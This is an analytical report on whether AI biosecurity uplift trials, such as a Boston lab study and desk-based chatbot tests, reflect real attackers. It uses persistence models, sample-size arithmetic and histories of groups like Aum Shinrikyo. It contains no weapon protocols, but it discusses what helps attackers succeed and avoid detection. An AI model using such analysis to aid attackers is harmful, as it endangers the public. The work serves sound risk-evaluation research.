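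How much the conditions matter depends on the attacker. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* distinguishes between lone actors, who gain information from AI but still struggle with the physical work, organised groups, which can pool skills and equipment, and insiders, who can bypass checks and monitoring. The Boston laboratory is fairly realistic for an insider who already has access to a good laboratory, but it is much better than what a lone actor working at home would have.

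The ban on human help is realistic for a lone actor who is afraid to ask anyone. Romero-Severson and colleagues kept their participants apart with such people in mind. For a member of a group, the ban can lead a trial to understate the chance of success and overstate how much AI raises it. Suppose that AI raises the chance of success from 5% to 7.5% for someone working alone, and from 9% to 10% for someone who can phone a microbiologist. A trial that bans phone calls would find a gain of 2.5 percentage points, although the second person gains only 1 point.

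Speed also matters more to an attacker working in secret, who could be discovered on any day, than to a student. In Boston, the AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average, and in fewer attempts. If the risk of discovery were 1% a day (an invented figure), working for six fewer days would make an attacker about 6% more likely to stay undetected. At 5% a day, the figure would be 36%. Measuring uplift only by how many people finish leaves out the benefit of finishing sooner.

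But attackers might use AI less freely than students do. The AI group in Boston sent an average of 23 prompts a day, on computers that recorded what they did, and 60% of the group's members uploaded images for the models to analyse. Someone who feared that an AI company would report them might ask less and reveal less, and so get less help. An attacker running an open-weight model on their own computer would not have this fear. It is also unclear how much asking less would matter. Heavier users in Boston had somewhat higher odds of success at cell culture, with an odds ratio of 1.39, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73.

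### Moral doubts and different aims

Volunteers in laboratory trials have no moral reason to hesitate, because everything they make is harmless. An attacker may have moral doubts at any stage, and some presumably give up because of them. These trials therefore probably overstate how many attackers would finish.

Desk-based trials may have the opposite problem. OpenAI's participants answered questions about creating a biological threat, a task that a decent person might find distasteful and put less effort into. This would lower scores with and without AI, and make determined attackers seem less capable than they are. It could also bias the estimate of uplift if using a chatbot made the work feel more or less personal. The size of these effects is unknown.

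An attacker's aim also determines what counts as success. Romero-Severson and colleagues contrast a lone, unskilled person who wants to cause a public disturbance with someone who wants to harm particular people, and argue that the measure of success should depend on the aim. A single pass mark will understate success for attackers who would settle for less and overstate it for those who need more. In Boston, Hong and colleagues recorded both full success and an intermediate milestone for each task. The AI group reached the milestone more often in every task except virus production, where it did slightly worse. Someone with modest aims might therefore gain from AI even where it does not raise the rate of full success.

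### Can payment replace motive?

Threat models often involve highly motivated and persistent people, so *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends paying participants in a way that makes them similarly motivated. It suggests a suitable hourly rate and bonuses for reaching milestones, and warns that incentives may have a "dramatic effect" on performance. This advice draws on interviews with people who have run uplift studies.

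Research on incentives gives less reason to expect a large effect. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The effects of financial incentives in experiments*, reviewed 74 studies that compared people who earned nothing, a little or a lot for performing well. Most often, the incentive made no difference to average performance. It tended to help when people did poorly for lack of effort. In one experiment, participants tried to remember 28 checks that an auditor might look for in a company. Those paid for correct answers recalled 12.0, and those on a flat fee recalled 9.8. But when participants only had to recognise the checks on a new list, paying for correct answers made little difference (16.3 against 15.8).

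Payment can even make people perform worse. In another experiment, participants predicted which students had won honours and were given a simple formula that was right 70% of the time. Participants who weren't paid for accuracy mostly followed the formula and got 66% right, while those paid for each correct answer tended to abandon it and got 63% right. A highly motivated novice might similarly overrule good advice from a chatbot, in which case a trial with less motivated volunteers would overstate the uplift.

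Camerer and Hogarth also found that adding a small reward changed performance more often than increasing an existing one. If uplift studies follow this pattern, adding a bonus for good answers to the written tasks in the Scale AI trial, which mostly offered none, would have made more difference than increasing the bonus in Boston.

Their review was informal, and they did not choose the studies at random, but a later experiment with very large rewards supports its findings. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues gave 1,236 college students in Nairobi problems that tend to produce errors of reasoning. One group earned nothing for correct answers, another could earn a standard payment, and a third could earn 100 times that payment, which was more than a month's income. Response times rose by 40% with the highest reward, but performance improved very little or not at all.

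A strong motive cannot make up for missing knowledge within an hour, but it can lead a person to acquire it over several months. Camerer and Hogarth note that useful skills build up over days or years, while experiments usually last one to three hours, and they have no doubt that incentives matter for long-term learning. Their review is therefore better evidence about five-hour desk studies than about eight-week laboratory studies.

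Motive may mainly affect how many hours people work. In three field experiments, DellaVigna, List and colleagues (2021) found that pay hardly changed how much workers produced in a fixed time, but strongly changed their willingness to do extra work. If malicious motives have a similar effect, attackers may achieve about as much in an hour as volunteers do, but work many more hours. The Boston trial fixed the hours and banned study at home, so in that case it would understate what a driven attacker could do, even if Active Site had doubled the bonus.

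Payment can also change who takes part by attracting people who come for the money, as Romero-Severson and colleagues warn. They add that the amount must not be coercive, which makes it impossible to match the motivation of someone prepared to go to prison for life. Researchers could at least separate payment's effect on who takes part from its effect on effort. They could recruit everyone on the same terms and then offer a bonus to a randomly chosen half, so that any difference between the halves would come from effort.

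Bonuses also give participants a reason to cheat, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out. If people in the internet-only group secretly used AI to earn a bonus, the two groups would become more alike and the trial would understate uplift.

### Can role-play replace motive?

Researchers can also ask participants to imagine that they are attackers, as RAND did in its red-team study. Reflection AI used its planning trial to assess how much its new model would help a "novice threat actor" plan the production of a virus that could be used as a weapon. The company concluded that neither its own model nor the comparison model offers such people material help. That conclusion is too strong, because the sample was small and included a significant outlier, and because the participants were presumably only playing the part of threat actors.

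Role-play can make participants consider problems they would otherwise ignore, such as how to avoid attracting attention, but it is much less likely to make them afraid. Camerer and Hogarth found that people take fewer risks when the rewards are real than they say they would when little is at stake. A volunteer playing a terrorist may therefore choose a bold plan that a real one would reject, and a high score for that plan would overstate what attackers can do.

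Asking volunteers to pretend to be attackers would probably change little in lab work, because keeping cells alive takes the same skill whatever their intended use. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest making tasks harder with tight time limits, incomplete supplies or mislabelled samples. They propose this mainly to prevent too many participants from succeeding without AI, but it would also expose volunteers to some of an attacker's practical difficulties without requiring them to pretend to mean harm.

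## How much does an attacker's persistence change the result?

A person who fails can try again, and a determined attacker may try far more often than any volunteer would. A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that someone succeeds on each try with probability p and, after each failure, gives up with probability q. Call the chance of eventual success S. The person either succeeds on the first try or fails, decides to carry on, and is back where they started, with the same chance S:

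S = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)S

Solving for S gives:

S = p ÷ (p + q − pq)

The table shows an invented example in which AI doubles the chance of success on each try from 1% to 2%. The ratios come from the unrounded figures.

| Chance of quitting after a failure | Eventual success without AI | Eventual success with AI | Gain | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (one try only) | 1% | 2% | 1 point | 2.00 |
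| 50% | 2% | 4% | 2 points | 1.98 |
| 10% | 9% | 17% | 8 points | 1.85 |
| 1% | 50% | 67% | 17 points | 1.34 |
| 0.1% | 91% | 95% | 4 points | 1.05 |

Persistence greatly increases the chance of success. It also shrinks the risk ratio, because persistent people often succeed without AI. The number of percentage points that AI adds rises with persistence to a peak of about 17, when the chance of quitting is between 1% and 2%, and then falls because almost everyone succeeds even without AI. A trial in which each person tried once would show a gain of 1 point and a ratio of 2, and both would be badly wrong for someone who quits 1% of the time.

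The odds ratio would be right, however. Rearranging the formula gives:

S ÷ (1 − S) = [p ÷ (1 − p)] ÷ q

The left side is the odds of eventual success, which equal the odds on a single try divided by q. If AI doesn't change q, then q cancels out of the ratio between the odds with and without AI, so the odds ratio is 2.02 in every row of the table. The odds ratio is therefore the best measure to apply to people more persistent than the participants, as long as the model holds.

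Someone with a 1% chance of quitting after each failed try is extremely persistent, and would make 100 tries on average if none worked. That is 300 days of work if each try takes three days, as in the Los Alamos task, and more than eight years if each takes a month.

### When the assumptions fail

In the model, every try has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, and nobody learns, gets arrested or runs out of money. This table shows what happens without AI when each of these assumptions fails. The numbers are again invented.

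| Assumption | Success if the person quits 50% of the time | Success if the person quits 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2% | 50% |
| Half of people can never succeed; the rest have a 2% chance per try | 2% | 34% |
| The chance per try rises by 1 point each time, up to 10% | 4% | 88% |
| The police catch 5% of people after each failure | 2% | 15% |
| Money runs out after ten tries | 2% | 9% |

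The assumptions matter a great deal for persistent people but hardly at all for people who give up easily. Arrest and lack of money also bring the risk ratio back towards 2 (to 1.76 and 1.91), because a person who is willing to try 100 times but can try only ten is not very persistent in practice.

Attempts are not independent if people keep repeating a mistake. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 31 people in Active Site's AI group were still using the wrong materials or method in their last attempt at the DNA task. None of them could have succeeded by repeating their plan more carefully.

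This affects how much AI can help a persistent person. In the second row of the table, half of the people have a plan that cannot work. If AI corrected all of those plans, the success rate would double from 1% to 2% on a single try, and from 34% to 67% eventually for people who quit 1% of the time. The risk ratio would be 2 however persistent people were. A trial in which everybody tries once would give the same result if AI instead doubled each person's chances, but the ratio for eventual success would then fall to 1.34.

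*Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) examined repeated failure in 170,350 attacks by 3,178 terrorist organisations, as well as in grant applications and start-up companies. It counted an attack as a success if it killed at least one person. Long runs of failures were much more common than they would be if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. Organisations that eventually succeeded had improved beforehand, wounding more people in the attack just before their first success than in their first attack. Those that never succeeded did not improve between their first and second attacks, although both groups had started at about the same level.

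The attackers in the study were organisations rather than individuals, and few of their attacks probably resembled a laboratory project. Still, the study suggests that some attackers learn from failure while others keep failing, so a single value of p would be too low for some and too high for others.

Yin and colleagues also found that organisations that never succeeded had failed about as many times in a row as those that eventually succeeded. The simple model predicts the same result, so this finding doesn't show that persistence makes no difference. If everyone has the same p and q, then among people who fail at least once, those who succeed and those who quit will have had equally long runs of failures on average, because people stop trying once they succeed.

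How fast people learn depends on the skill. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak draw on the laboratory experience of SecureBio's scientists to estimate that a beginner needs days to master basic manual techniques with supervision, or weeks without it. They estimate that learning to run a whole procedure takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. If they are right, an attacker's chances would improve quickly at first and then much more slowly. In the Los Alamos trial, four of the ten participants succeeded on their first attempt, and three of the other six succeeded on their second. That slight rise in the success rate is consistent with learning, but the numbers are small, and an expert had given some guidance between attempts.

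The AI may also improve while a person is trying. A researcher on the Active Site trial, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that four new frontier models came out during the trial. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models in 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that models had made in 2025, so someone who got stuck on bad advice in 2025 could ask again a year later. Attackers who persist for years therefore benefit from models that did not exist when they started, and an eight-week trial cannot measure that benefit.

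### The Los Alamos rule on sample size

As a rule of thumb, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that the number of people in the AI group should be about one divided by the probability that an attacker would stop using the AI system after a recent failure. For a highly dedicated attacker with a 1% chance of stopping, that means at least 100 people. They reason that researchers studying such an attacker should want to detect successes that happen about 1% of the time.

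Rare successes matter more when attackers are persistent, as the rule implies. If each try has a 1% chance of success, someone who quits 1% of the time will eventually succeed in about half of cases. A study in which 100 people try once has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). With only five people, the size of the AI group at Los Alamos, the chance is 5%, so the study would probably miss something that a determined attacker could exploit. By the rule, five people are enough only for an attacker who quits 20% of the time.

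But 100 people are too few for a reassuring result. Even if all of them failed, the true success rate could be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. According to the model, someone who quits 1% of the time would then succeed in 75% of cases. To lower that 75% to 10%, researchers would need about 2,700 people, all of whom failed.

A sample of 100 people is also too small to measure uplift. Researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 1% to 2%. The rule could help researchers find out whether anyone succeeds with AI, but not whether AI made them more likely to succeed.

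A more basic problem is that having 100 people try once is different from having one person try 100 times. Suppose that one of the 100 people succeeds. It may be that one person in 100 has the necessary skill and always succeeds, while the others never could. A randomly chosen attacker would then have a 1% chance of succeeding, however often they tried. Or everyone may have an independent 1% chance on each try. An attacker with a 1% chance of quitting after each failure would then have a 50% chance of eventually succeeding. If people also learn, as in the third row of the table above, that chance is 88%. In all three cases, the study would find an average of one success per 100 people.

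The rule also concerns people who stop using the AI system, but they may not have given up on the attack. An attacker who loses patience with a chatbot can go back to textbooks or ask a friend. Romero-Severson and colleagues offer the rule tentatively and say there is no objective way to determine the best size for a study. The rule is a reasonable argument against tiny trials, but it doesn't make 100 a safe number.

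### Eight weeks and an attacker's time

Letting the same people try repeatedly gives better evidence about persistence. The Active Site trial allowed unlimited attempts within its 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all. The desk-based trials allowed much less time, up to five hours at OpenAI and up to 13 hours on the longest tasks set by Zhang and colleagues. But someone working full-time would reach 156 hours in just under four weeks, and would have about 13 times as long in a year. Someone working ten hours a week would reach it in under four months. An attacker could also study at home, which the trial banned.

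Although the trial allowed unlimited attempts, participants made only a handful in practice. Hong and colleagues report that people who succeeded at DNA assembly or virus production typically needed two attempts, while those who succeeded at cell culture typically needed three with AI and four without. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what happens after 20 or 100 failures.

Participants also had less time for the later tasks, because they had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. The median time to do so was 31 days with AI and 45 without, out of about 53. This left a typical participant roughly three weeks for virus production with AI and about one week without it. In its own summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site attributes the low success rates partly to the "compressed timeframe".

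The cell culture results allow a rough guess about a longer trial. If people in each group succeeded at a constant rate that matched these medians, about 69% would succeed with AI by the end of the trial and 56% without, close to the actual 68.8% and 55.3%. If the same rates continued, 91% and 80% would have succeeded after about 15 weeks, and 98% and 94% after six months. The gap would shrink from 14 points to about 10 and then 4. If this guess is right, AI mostly helps people succeed sooner at a task they would eventually manage without it.

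This extrapolation is probably too optimistic for both groups, because the most able people succeed first and the rest may never succeed. It also can't be extended to the harder tasks, because only nine people completed the core sequence and their completion times did not differ significantly between the groups. A rough calculation from the reported averages suggests these nine finished with more than two weeks to spare, but nobody knows whether the other 144 needed another month, another year or a different plan.

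Step-by-step results seem more useful here because they include people who failed. Hong and colleagues argue that participants who reach later steps may be more likely to finish eventually. If so, the AI group's lead on 21 of 22 steps suggests that more time would have helped that group. This argument is plausible for cell culture, where each step requires healthy cells. It is less convincing for DNA assembly, where one step counted as complete once a person had requested materials, even the wrong ones, so someone could get far through a procedure that had no chance of working.

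Researchers could also measure how much time AI saves. In a small pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a piece of AI training software run faster. Those who used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two AI models and did not involve biology, but the measure suits persistent attackers well. Suppose someone has time for ten tries, each with a 1% chance of success, and has a 1% chance of quitting after each failure. If AI made each try 1.8 times faster but no more likely to work, they could fit in 18 tries, and their chance of success would rise from 9% to 15%. A trial that gave everyone a single try would show no uplift.

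### Could AI keep people from giving up?

In the model so far, AI changes only how well or how quickly people work, but it could also change how soon they quit. Halving q has nearly the same effect as doubling p. For someone with a 1% chance of success per try who quits after 10% of failures, either change would raise eventual success from 9% to about 17%, and both together would raise it to 29%. If AI doubled both p and q, the two effects would almost exactly cancel out.

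*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments in which 1,222 people solved fraction problems or answered reading questions. Some had a chatbot for most of the session, then lost it without warning for the last three problems. Everyone could skip problems without penalty. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot skipped fewer problems than the comparison group while they had it, but more after they lost it (20% compared with 11%).

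The first experiment excluded people who could not solve basic fractions, but a weak participant could pass this test by copying the chatbot's answers. A second experiment fixed this flaw, and its skip rates were 10% and 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reading experiment did find a significant difference, 8% compared with 1%. People who said they had mostly asked for direct answers skipped more than those who had asked for hints, but participants chose how to use the chatbot, so this may partly reflect differences between the people in each group.

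These results suggest that AI may keep people going while they have it and make them quicker to quit if they lose it. An attacker could lose access when a company closes their account. But the sessions lasted about 15 minutes, the chatbot had the correct answers, and skipping a fraction problem is very different from abandoning a plan that someone has worked on for months. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect lasts or builds up with longer use.

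The Boston trial lasted much longer, and its two groups lost almost equal numbers of people, so there is no sign that AI kept participants from leaving. Two of the 13 people lost from the AI group left within 48 hours, without ever using the models. The groups were too small to rule out that AI raised or lowered the dropout rate by more than 10 percentage points. Both groups also reported similar levels of frustration and effort. But Active Site paid people by the hour to attend, so participants who had privately given up on a task still had a good reason to come. How often people tried again after a failed attempt would be a better measure of q, and researchers could estimate it for each group from the trial's records of attempts.

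## Who has actually tried to obtain biological or chemical weapons?

In the best-documented attempts to make biological or chemical weapons, people with scientific or medical training usually did the technical work, and most of them had the backing of an organisation. The hundreds of lesser-known cases mostly involve people with much less skill. How closely a student volunteer resembles an attacker therefore depends on which kind of attacker the volunteer is meant to represent.

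### Five well-documented cases

According to Bleek in *CNS Issue Brief*, the Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive biological weapons programme of any non-state group discovered so far. Much of the evidence comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), the report of a long project at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led the project. According to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, his team interviewed key members of the cult, including some on death row.

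Seiichi Endo, the lead biologist of the cult Aum Shinrikyo, had done graduate work in virology, and its lead chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, had a master's degree in organic chemistry. Both were 30 or younger when they began. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research institute GovAI, cites an estimate that Aum spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction. The biological programme began in 1990 and has no confirmed victims. The chemists produced a nerve agent, and in 1995 members of the cult released it on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

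Danzig attributed the difference partly to practical skill. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports his view that a properly trained chemist could follow a recipe, but that growing bacteria took a "hands-on feel". Endo had more scientific education than nearly all the participants in Active Site's Boston trial. If Danzig is right, choosing volunteers with the same education as attackers will not match them on the practical skill that matters most.

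The cult kept trying for about five years, and Bleek concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade it. Righetti describes how it gave up on biological agents and made a chemical one instead. A trial that gives everyone the same task can show how long people stick with one method, but not how long they would pursue a goal by any means available.

The Rajneeshees, followers of an Indian guru who had founded a commune in Oregon, needed much less skill. In 1984 they contaminated food in local restaurants with bacteria, as a rehearsal for making voters too ill to vote in a county election. The attack made 751 people ill and killed nobody. About a dozen people joined the plot, but no more than four worked on the bacteria, under a nurse's direction in the commune's medical laboratory. Health officials at first blamed the restaurants' food handlers. The plot became known a year later, after the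 commune's leaders fell out and the guru publicly accused his former deputies.

Al-Qaeda's leaders said openly in the late 1990s that they wanted biological weapons. After the invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, US forces found documents and facilities from an early anthrax weapons programme. Yazid Sufaat, a 37-year-old former Malaysian army officer with a biology degree from an American university, had worked on it for several months. Of the people in these five cases, he comes closest to meeting Anthropic's lower threshold of an undergraduate STEM degree. The programme produced no known weapon. Money was probably not the main obstacle, since Righetti cites an estimate that al-Qaeda's income was $30 million a year.

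Unlike al-Qaeda, the Islamic State controlled territory, including Mosul and its university laboratories, and had recruited a veteran of Saddam Hussein's chemical weapons programme. In *Foundational Datasets*, Binder (2025) attributes a surge in chemical attacks between 2014 and 2017 to the group. He notes that insurgents often have more resources and a more stable base than terrorists do, and argues that researchers have wrongly treated the two as one problem for decades.

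The fifth case probably involved only one person. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins had acted alone. He was a 55-year-old microbiologist with a doctorate who had studied anthrax for about 20 years at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. A committee of the US National Academies reported in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The FBI also relied on other evidence, such as his unusual hours in the laboratory, so this finding does not clear Ivins, but it makes him a less certain example of what a lone insider can do.

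### What the databases count

Five famous cases are a poor basis for generalising, so researchers have tried to collect all the others. In *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, Carus (2001) surveyed the illicit use of biological agents in the twentieth century. He complained that many policymakers had an apocalyptic view of a subject they understood poorly. Righetti counted 14 cases in this survey in which terrorists took an interest in biological weapons, and eight in which they obtained them.

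*Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced a much larger database of 517 events from 1990 to 2017 involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and people outside governments. An event can be an attack, an attempt to get hold of material or a plot that was never carried out. Its successor, described in Binder's 2025 report, has 593 events up to 2024. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, and only 28 of those used a biological agent. Every biological attack since 2011 has used a toxin, a poison that living things produce, rather than a germ. Attacks of all kinds in the database killed at least 546 people in 35 years.

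The share of lone actors in the record depends heavily on the unit of counting:

| What researchers count | Lone actors' share |
|---|---|
| Events, 1990 to 2024 | 14% |
| Named individuals, 1932 to 2024 | 34% |
| Perpetrators, with each group, cell or lone actor counted once | 57% |

The last figure comes from *Anatomizing Chemical and Biological Non-State Adversaries* (Ackerman, Bale and colleagues, 2014), which covers 163 perpetrators whose involvement was fairly certain. Groups account for most events partly because one group can carry out dozens, and partly because the list of events leaves out most purely criminal cases, which usually involve people acting alone. The other two counts include those cases.

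Those criminals make up most of the lone actors. Of the 541 named individuals on Binder's list, 184 acted alone, and 136 of those 184 had criminal motives. Only 27 people, or 5% of the list, acted alone and had a known ideological motive. The novice in an uplift study usually stands in for this kind of lone terrorist. Such people have been rare, but they still matter because AI could change who succeeds.

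The criminal cases also suggest that people can cause mass deaths without an advanced education. Binder identifies 12 individuals whose plots killed five or more people each, 203 in total. All 12 had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. But these cases mostly provide little evidence about difficult laboratory work. Binder finds that sophisticated biological efforts are extremely rare and limited to criminal activity involving insiders, who have access to materials or facilities through their work.

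### Education, age and division of labour

Most known perpetrators whose education is known had been in higher education. Ackerman and colleagues had this information for only 74 of the 426 people they named. Of those 74, 73% had at least some higher education and 45% had at least started a postgraduate course. In Binder's newer list, 105 of the 148 people with a known level of education (71%) had been to university.

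The true share could be anywhere from 19%, if none of the other 393 people went to university, to 92%, if all of them did. The people whose education is known are probably not typical. Binder explains that news reports rely on officials, who seldom provide detailed biographies. Reporters are presumably more likely to mention a suspect's education when he is a doctor than when he left school at 16, which would make perpetrators look more educated than they are. Medicine, including pharmacy, is the most common field among those whose background is known.

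Binder concludes that these people generally lack significant chemical or biological skill. If so, Boston's restriction to people with almost no laboratory experience was realistic for most recorded cases, but not for the few that involved difficult biology.

The two groups differ more clearly in age. The people Ackerman and colleagues studied were 38 on average when they became involved, and ranged from 14 to 75, while participants in Boston averaged about 23 or 24. An extra 14 years gives a person time to gain practical experience, savings and a job with laboratory access, even if their formal education ended at the same point.

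Most people involved in a plot never do the technical work. Among the 317 individuals whose participation was fairly certain, some of whom had several roles, 71% helped with logistics, 60% helped carry out the attack and 57% took part in decisions, but only 24% helped produce the weapon. Laboratory trials test only production, and each participant has to do all of it.

A group needs only a few capable members. If 5% of possible recruits were able to do the laboratory work, a group of 20 picked at random would have a 64% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95^20). A group that looked for scientists, as Aum did, would have a better chance. The average performance of volunteers can therefore greatly understate what a group could do, and the best performance in a large trial may be more informative.

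Groups also have weaknesses, since each new member could talk to the police or fall out with the leaders, as happened in Oregon. Volunteers who work alone in a supervised laboratory don't have these problems, and a trial that simply put them into teams would give them a group's advantages without its risk of betrayal.

### Lone-actor terrorists and paid volunteers

Because so few lone terrorists have pursued chemical or biological weapons, researchers know more about those who used guns and bombs. In *Bombing Alone*, Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014) studied 119 lone-actor terrorists in the United States and Europe and found no uniform profile. The forensic psychiatrist Michael Welner gives the figures in a review of the paper. The perpetrators were between 15 and 69 years old. Roughly three-quarters had attended university, but about a third of the whole sample had left without a degree. At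 the time of the attack or arrest, 50% had jobs, 40% were unemployed and only 10% were students.

These terrorists therefore resembled Boston's participants more in education than in circumstances. A ban on participants with convictions would also have excluded the 41% of the terrorists who had one.

Many had prepared in ways that AI might affect. According to Welner, 46% had learned from online sources, and about one in five had received hands-on training. In 58% of cases, other people knew specific details of their research, planning or preparation. AI could make some attackers harder to detect by answering questions that they would otherwise have asked a person, and an uplift study that measures only technical success would miss this effect.

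Welner doubts that all 119 belong in the same category. Gill and colleagues included isolated pairs and the Oklahoma City bomber Timothy McVeigh, who had accomplices. Welner suspects that people who can cooperate with even one partner differ from those who can't. His objection matters for laboratory trials because everyone in them has to work alone, while two people can divide the work and notice each other's mistakes.

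*The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) has the most directly relevant comparison for uplift studies, between 125 lone-actor terrorists and 2,108 volunteers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The average ages were similar, at 34 for the terrorists and 30 for the volunteers, but 98% of the terrorists were men, compared with 45% of the volunteers.

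The terrorists were more likely to be unemployed and to have criminal convictions, military experience, a diagnosed mental disorder or a history of substance abuse. They were also more thrill-seeking and had less self-control. The volunteers were more likely to have been to university. If these differences also apply to people who attempt biological attacks, volunteers probably have more patience for weeks of repetitive laboratory work, so trials would overstate how many attackers would finish it.

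The volunteers answered a survey, though, while the researchers looked for evidence of the terrorists' traits in court documents, news reports and other public sources. They could easily have missed a trait that no source mentioned. This makes the terrorists' higher rates of some traits, such as convictions, more believable than their lower rates of others. For example, the volunteers reported more financial problems and more difficult relationships, but journalists may not have known about the terrorists' debts and arguments.

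It is also unclear how well bombers and gunmen represent people who would choose biological weapons. HSToday's *Lone-Actor Terrorism* reports a median age of 27 across 417 incidents, which is close to a student's age and well below the average of 38 among the chemical and biological perpetrators. Impulsive people can carry out a shooting within days, but months of laboratory work will tend to discourage them. Those who remain may be older and more patient, and perhaps more like volunteers in temperament.

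### How long plotters kept trying

Ackerman and colleagues knew when 63 of the more certain perpetrators started and stopped their activity. More than half were active for less than a year, and over three-quarters for two years or less, although one lone poisoner continued for three decades. An active period may contain long gaps, and it may end because of an arrest rather than a loss of interest.

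Righetti tried to estimate effort instead. He combined case studies, research on terrorists' preparations and a survey of forecasters and biosecurity experts. His starting point is people who would spend at least a month trying to make a virus as a weapon. He estimates that 32% of them would continue for three months, 16% for six months, 8% for a year and 4% for two years. These figures closely fit a simple rule:

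share still trying after t months = 1 ÷ t

By this rule, half would give up within two months, so the Boston trial lasted about as long as the typical plotter would keep trying. But the typical plotter would probably fail. In the survey, the median estimate of a STEM graduate's chance of making a virus was 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Righetti calculates that 85% of the STEM graduates who succeed would have spent at least six months trying, and 63% at least a year.

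If those judgements are roughly right, an eight-week trial can represent most people who would try but miss most of those who would succeed. The estimates are very uncertain, especially for long periods. In the case studies alone, estimates of the share still trying after a year range from 5% to 45%, and they are based on subjective readings of public reports.

Some plotters who give up on a biological or chemical weapon turn to conventional ones. Binder's database has 32 plots that the plotters are known to have abandoned, and at least 12 of these led to a plot with conventional weapons. In 2017 an Islamic State cell in Sydney went from planning a chemical attack to trying to bomb an aircraft, and then back to a chemical attack before the police intervened. If AI made a biological plot seem more promising, some attackers who now switch to bombs might continue with it. A trial could not show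 this effect, because the volunteers all work on the assigned task and cannot switch to another weapon.

### Recent cases and chatbots

In November 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a 35-year-old physician and two other men over an alleged plot involving the poison ricin. The physician's degree was from a Chinese university. If the allegations are true, he fits Binder's data, where medical training is common and toxins account for about half of biological events. He would also have had far more scientific education than most participants in Boston, though a medical degree does not necessarily include much laboratory work.

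Investigators have linked chatbots to attackers in two American cases from 2025, both involving explosives. On 1 January a 37-year-old soldier in the US Army's special forces blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas and killed himself. The police said he had used ChatGPT in his planning, and OpenAI replied that the model had given him already public information. In May a 25-year-old man died when he bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The FBI said he had asked an AI chat program about explosives.

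These cases show that some attackers use chatbots, but not that the chatbots helped them succeed. The soldier had years of military training and might have managed without a chatbot. The two men also had little in common apart from using one, so their cases don't give researchers a profile to match when recruiting volunteers.

### Attackers and participants side by side

The table compares the five main cases with a typical participant in the Boston trial. The entry for the anthrax letters assumes that the FBI identified the right man.

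| Case | People | Age and training | Money and facilities | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | Technical team within a large cult | Lead scientists aged 30 or under at the start, with graduate training | About $60 million; own laboratories | About five years | Biological efforts failed; nerve agent killed more than a dozen people in Tokyo |
| Rajneeshees | About a dozen plotters, at most four of them in the laboratory | A nurse in charge | Commune's medical laboratory | Months | 751 people ill, no deaths |
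| Al-Qaeda in Afghanistan | A few specialists | Biology graduate aged 37 | Group income of about $30 million a year; small laboratory | Several months of work by the graduate | No known weapon |
| Islamic State | Specialists within an insurgent army | Included a veteran of a state programme | Territory and university laboratories | Surge in attacks lasting about three years | Repeated chemical attacks |
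| Anthrax letters, 2001 | One | Microbiologist aged 55 with a doctorate | Government laboratory | About 20 years of lawful experience | Five deaths, 17 others ill |
| Participant in Boston | One, with no human help | Undergraduate aged 23 or 24 with at most two weeks of laboratory experience | Fully stocked laboratory | Up to 156 hours over eight weeks | 5.2% finished the core sequence with AI and 6.6% without |

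Sufaat had the kind of degree that many of the participants were studying for, and Aum's lead scientists were only a few years older than the participants. The Boston trial also tested people with little practical skill, who are common in the databases. But none of the main figures in the table was a student with almost no relevant training. Even the nurse in Oregon had professional experience and a working laboratory.

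The facilities are a partial match. Boston's participants had better equipment than most people in the databases could have obtained, but so did Ivins and probably some of the Islamic State's specialists. Ivins and those specialists had more experience and more time than the students. An uplift study could reduce these differences more easily than the others, by recruiting older people with laboratory jobs and letting them work for longer.

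### Bias in the historical record

Both the databases and the famous cases leave out plots that nobody discovered. Most of these plots probably failed, so their absence makes attackers look more successful than they are:

success rate in the record = (s × a) ÷ [s × a + (1 − s) × b]

Here s is the true success rate, a is the chance that a success becomes public, and b is the chance that a failure does. If 5% of attempts succeed, and 90% of successes but only 10% of failures become public, then the success rate among publicly known attempts will be 32%.

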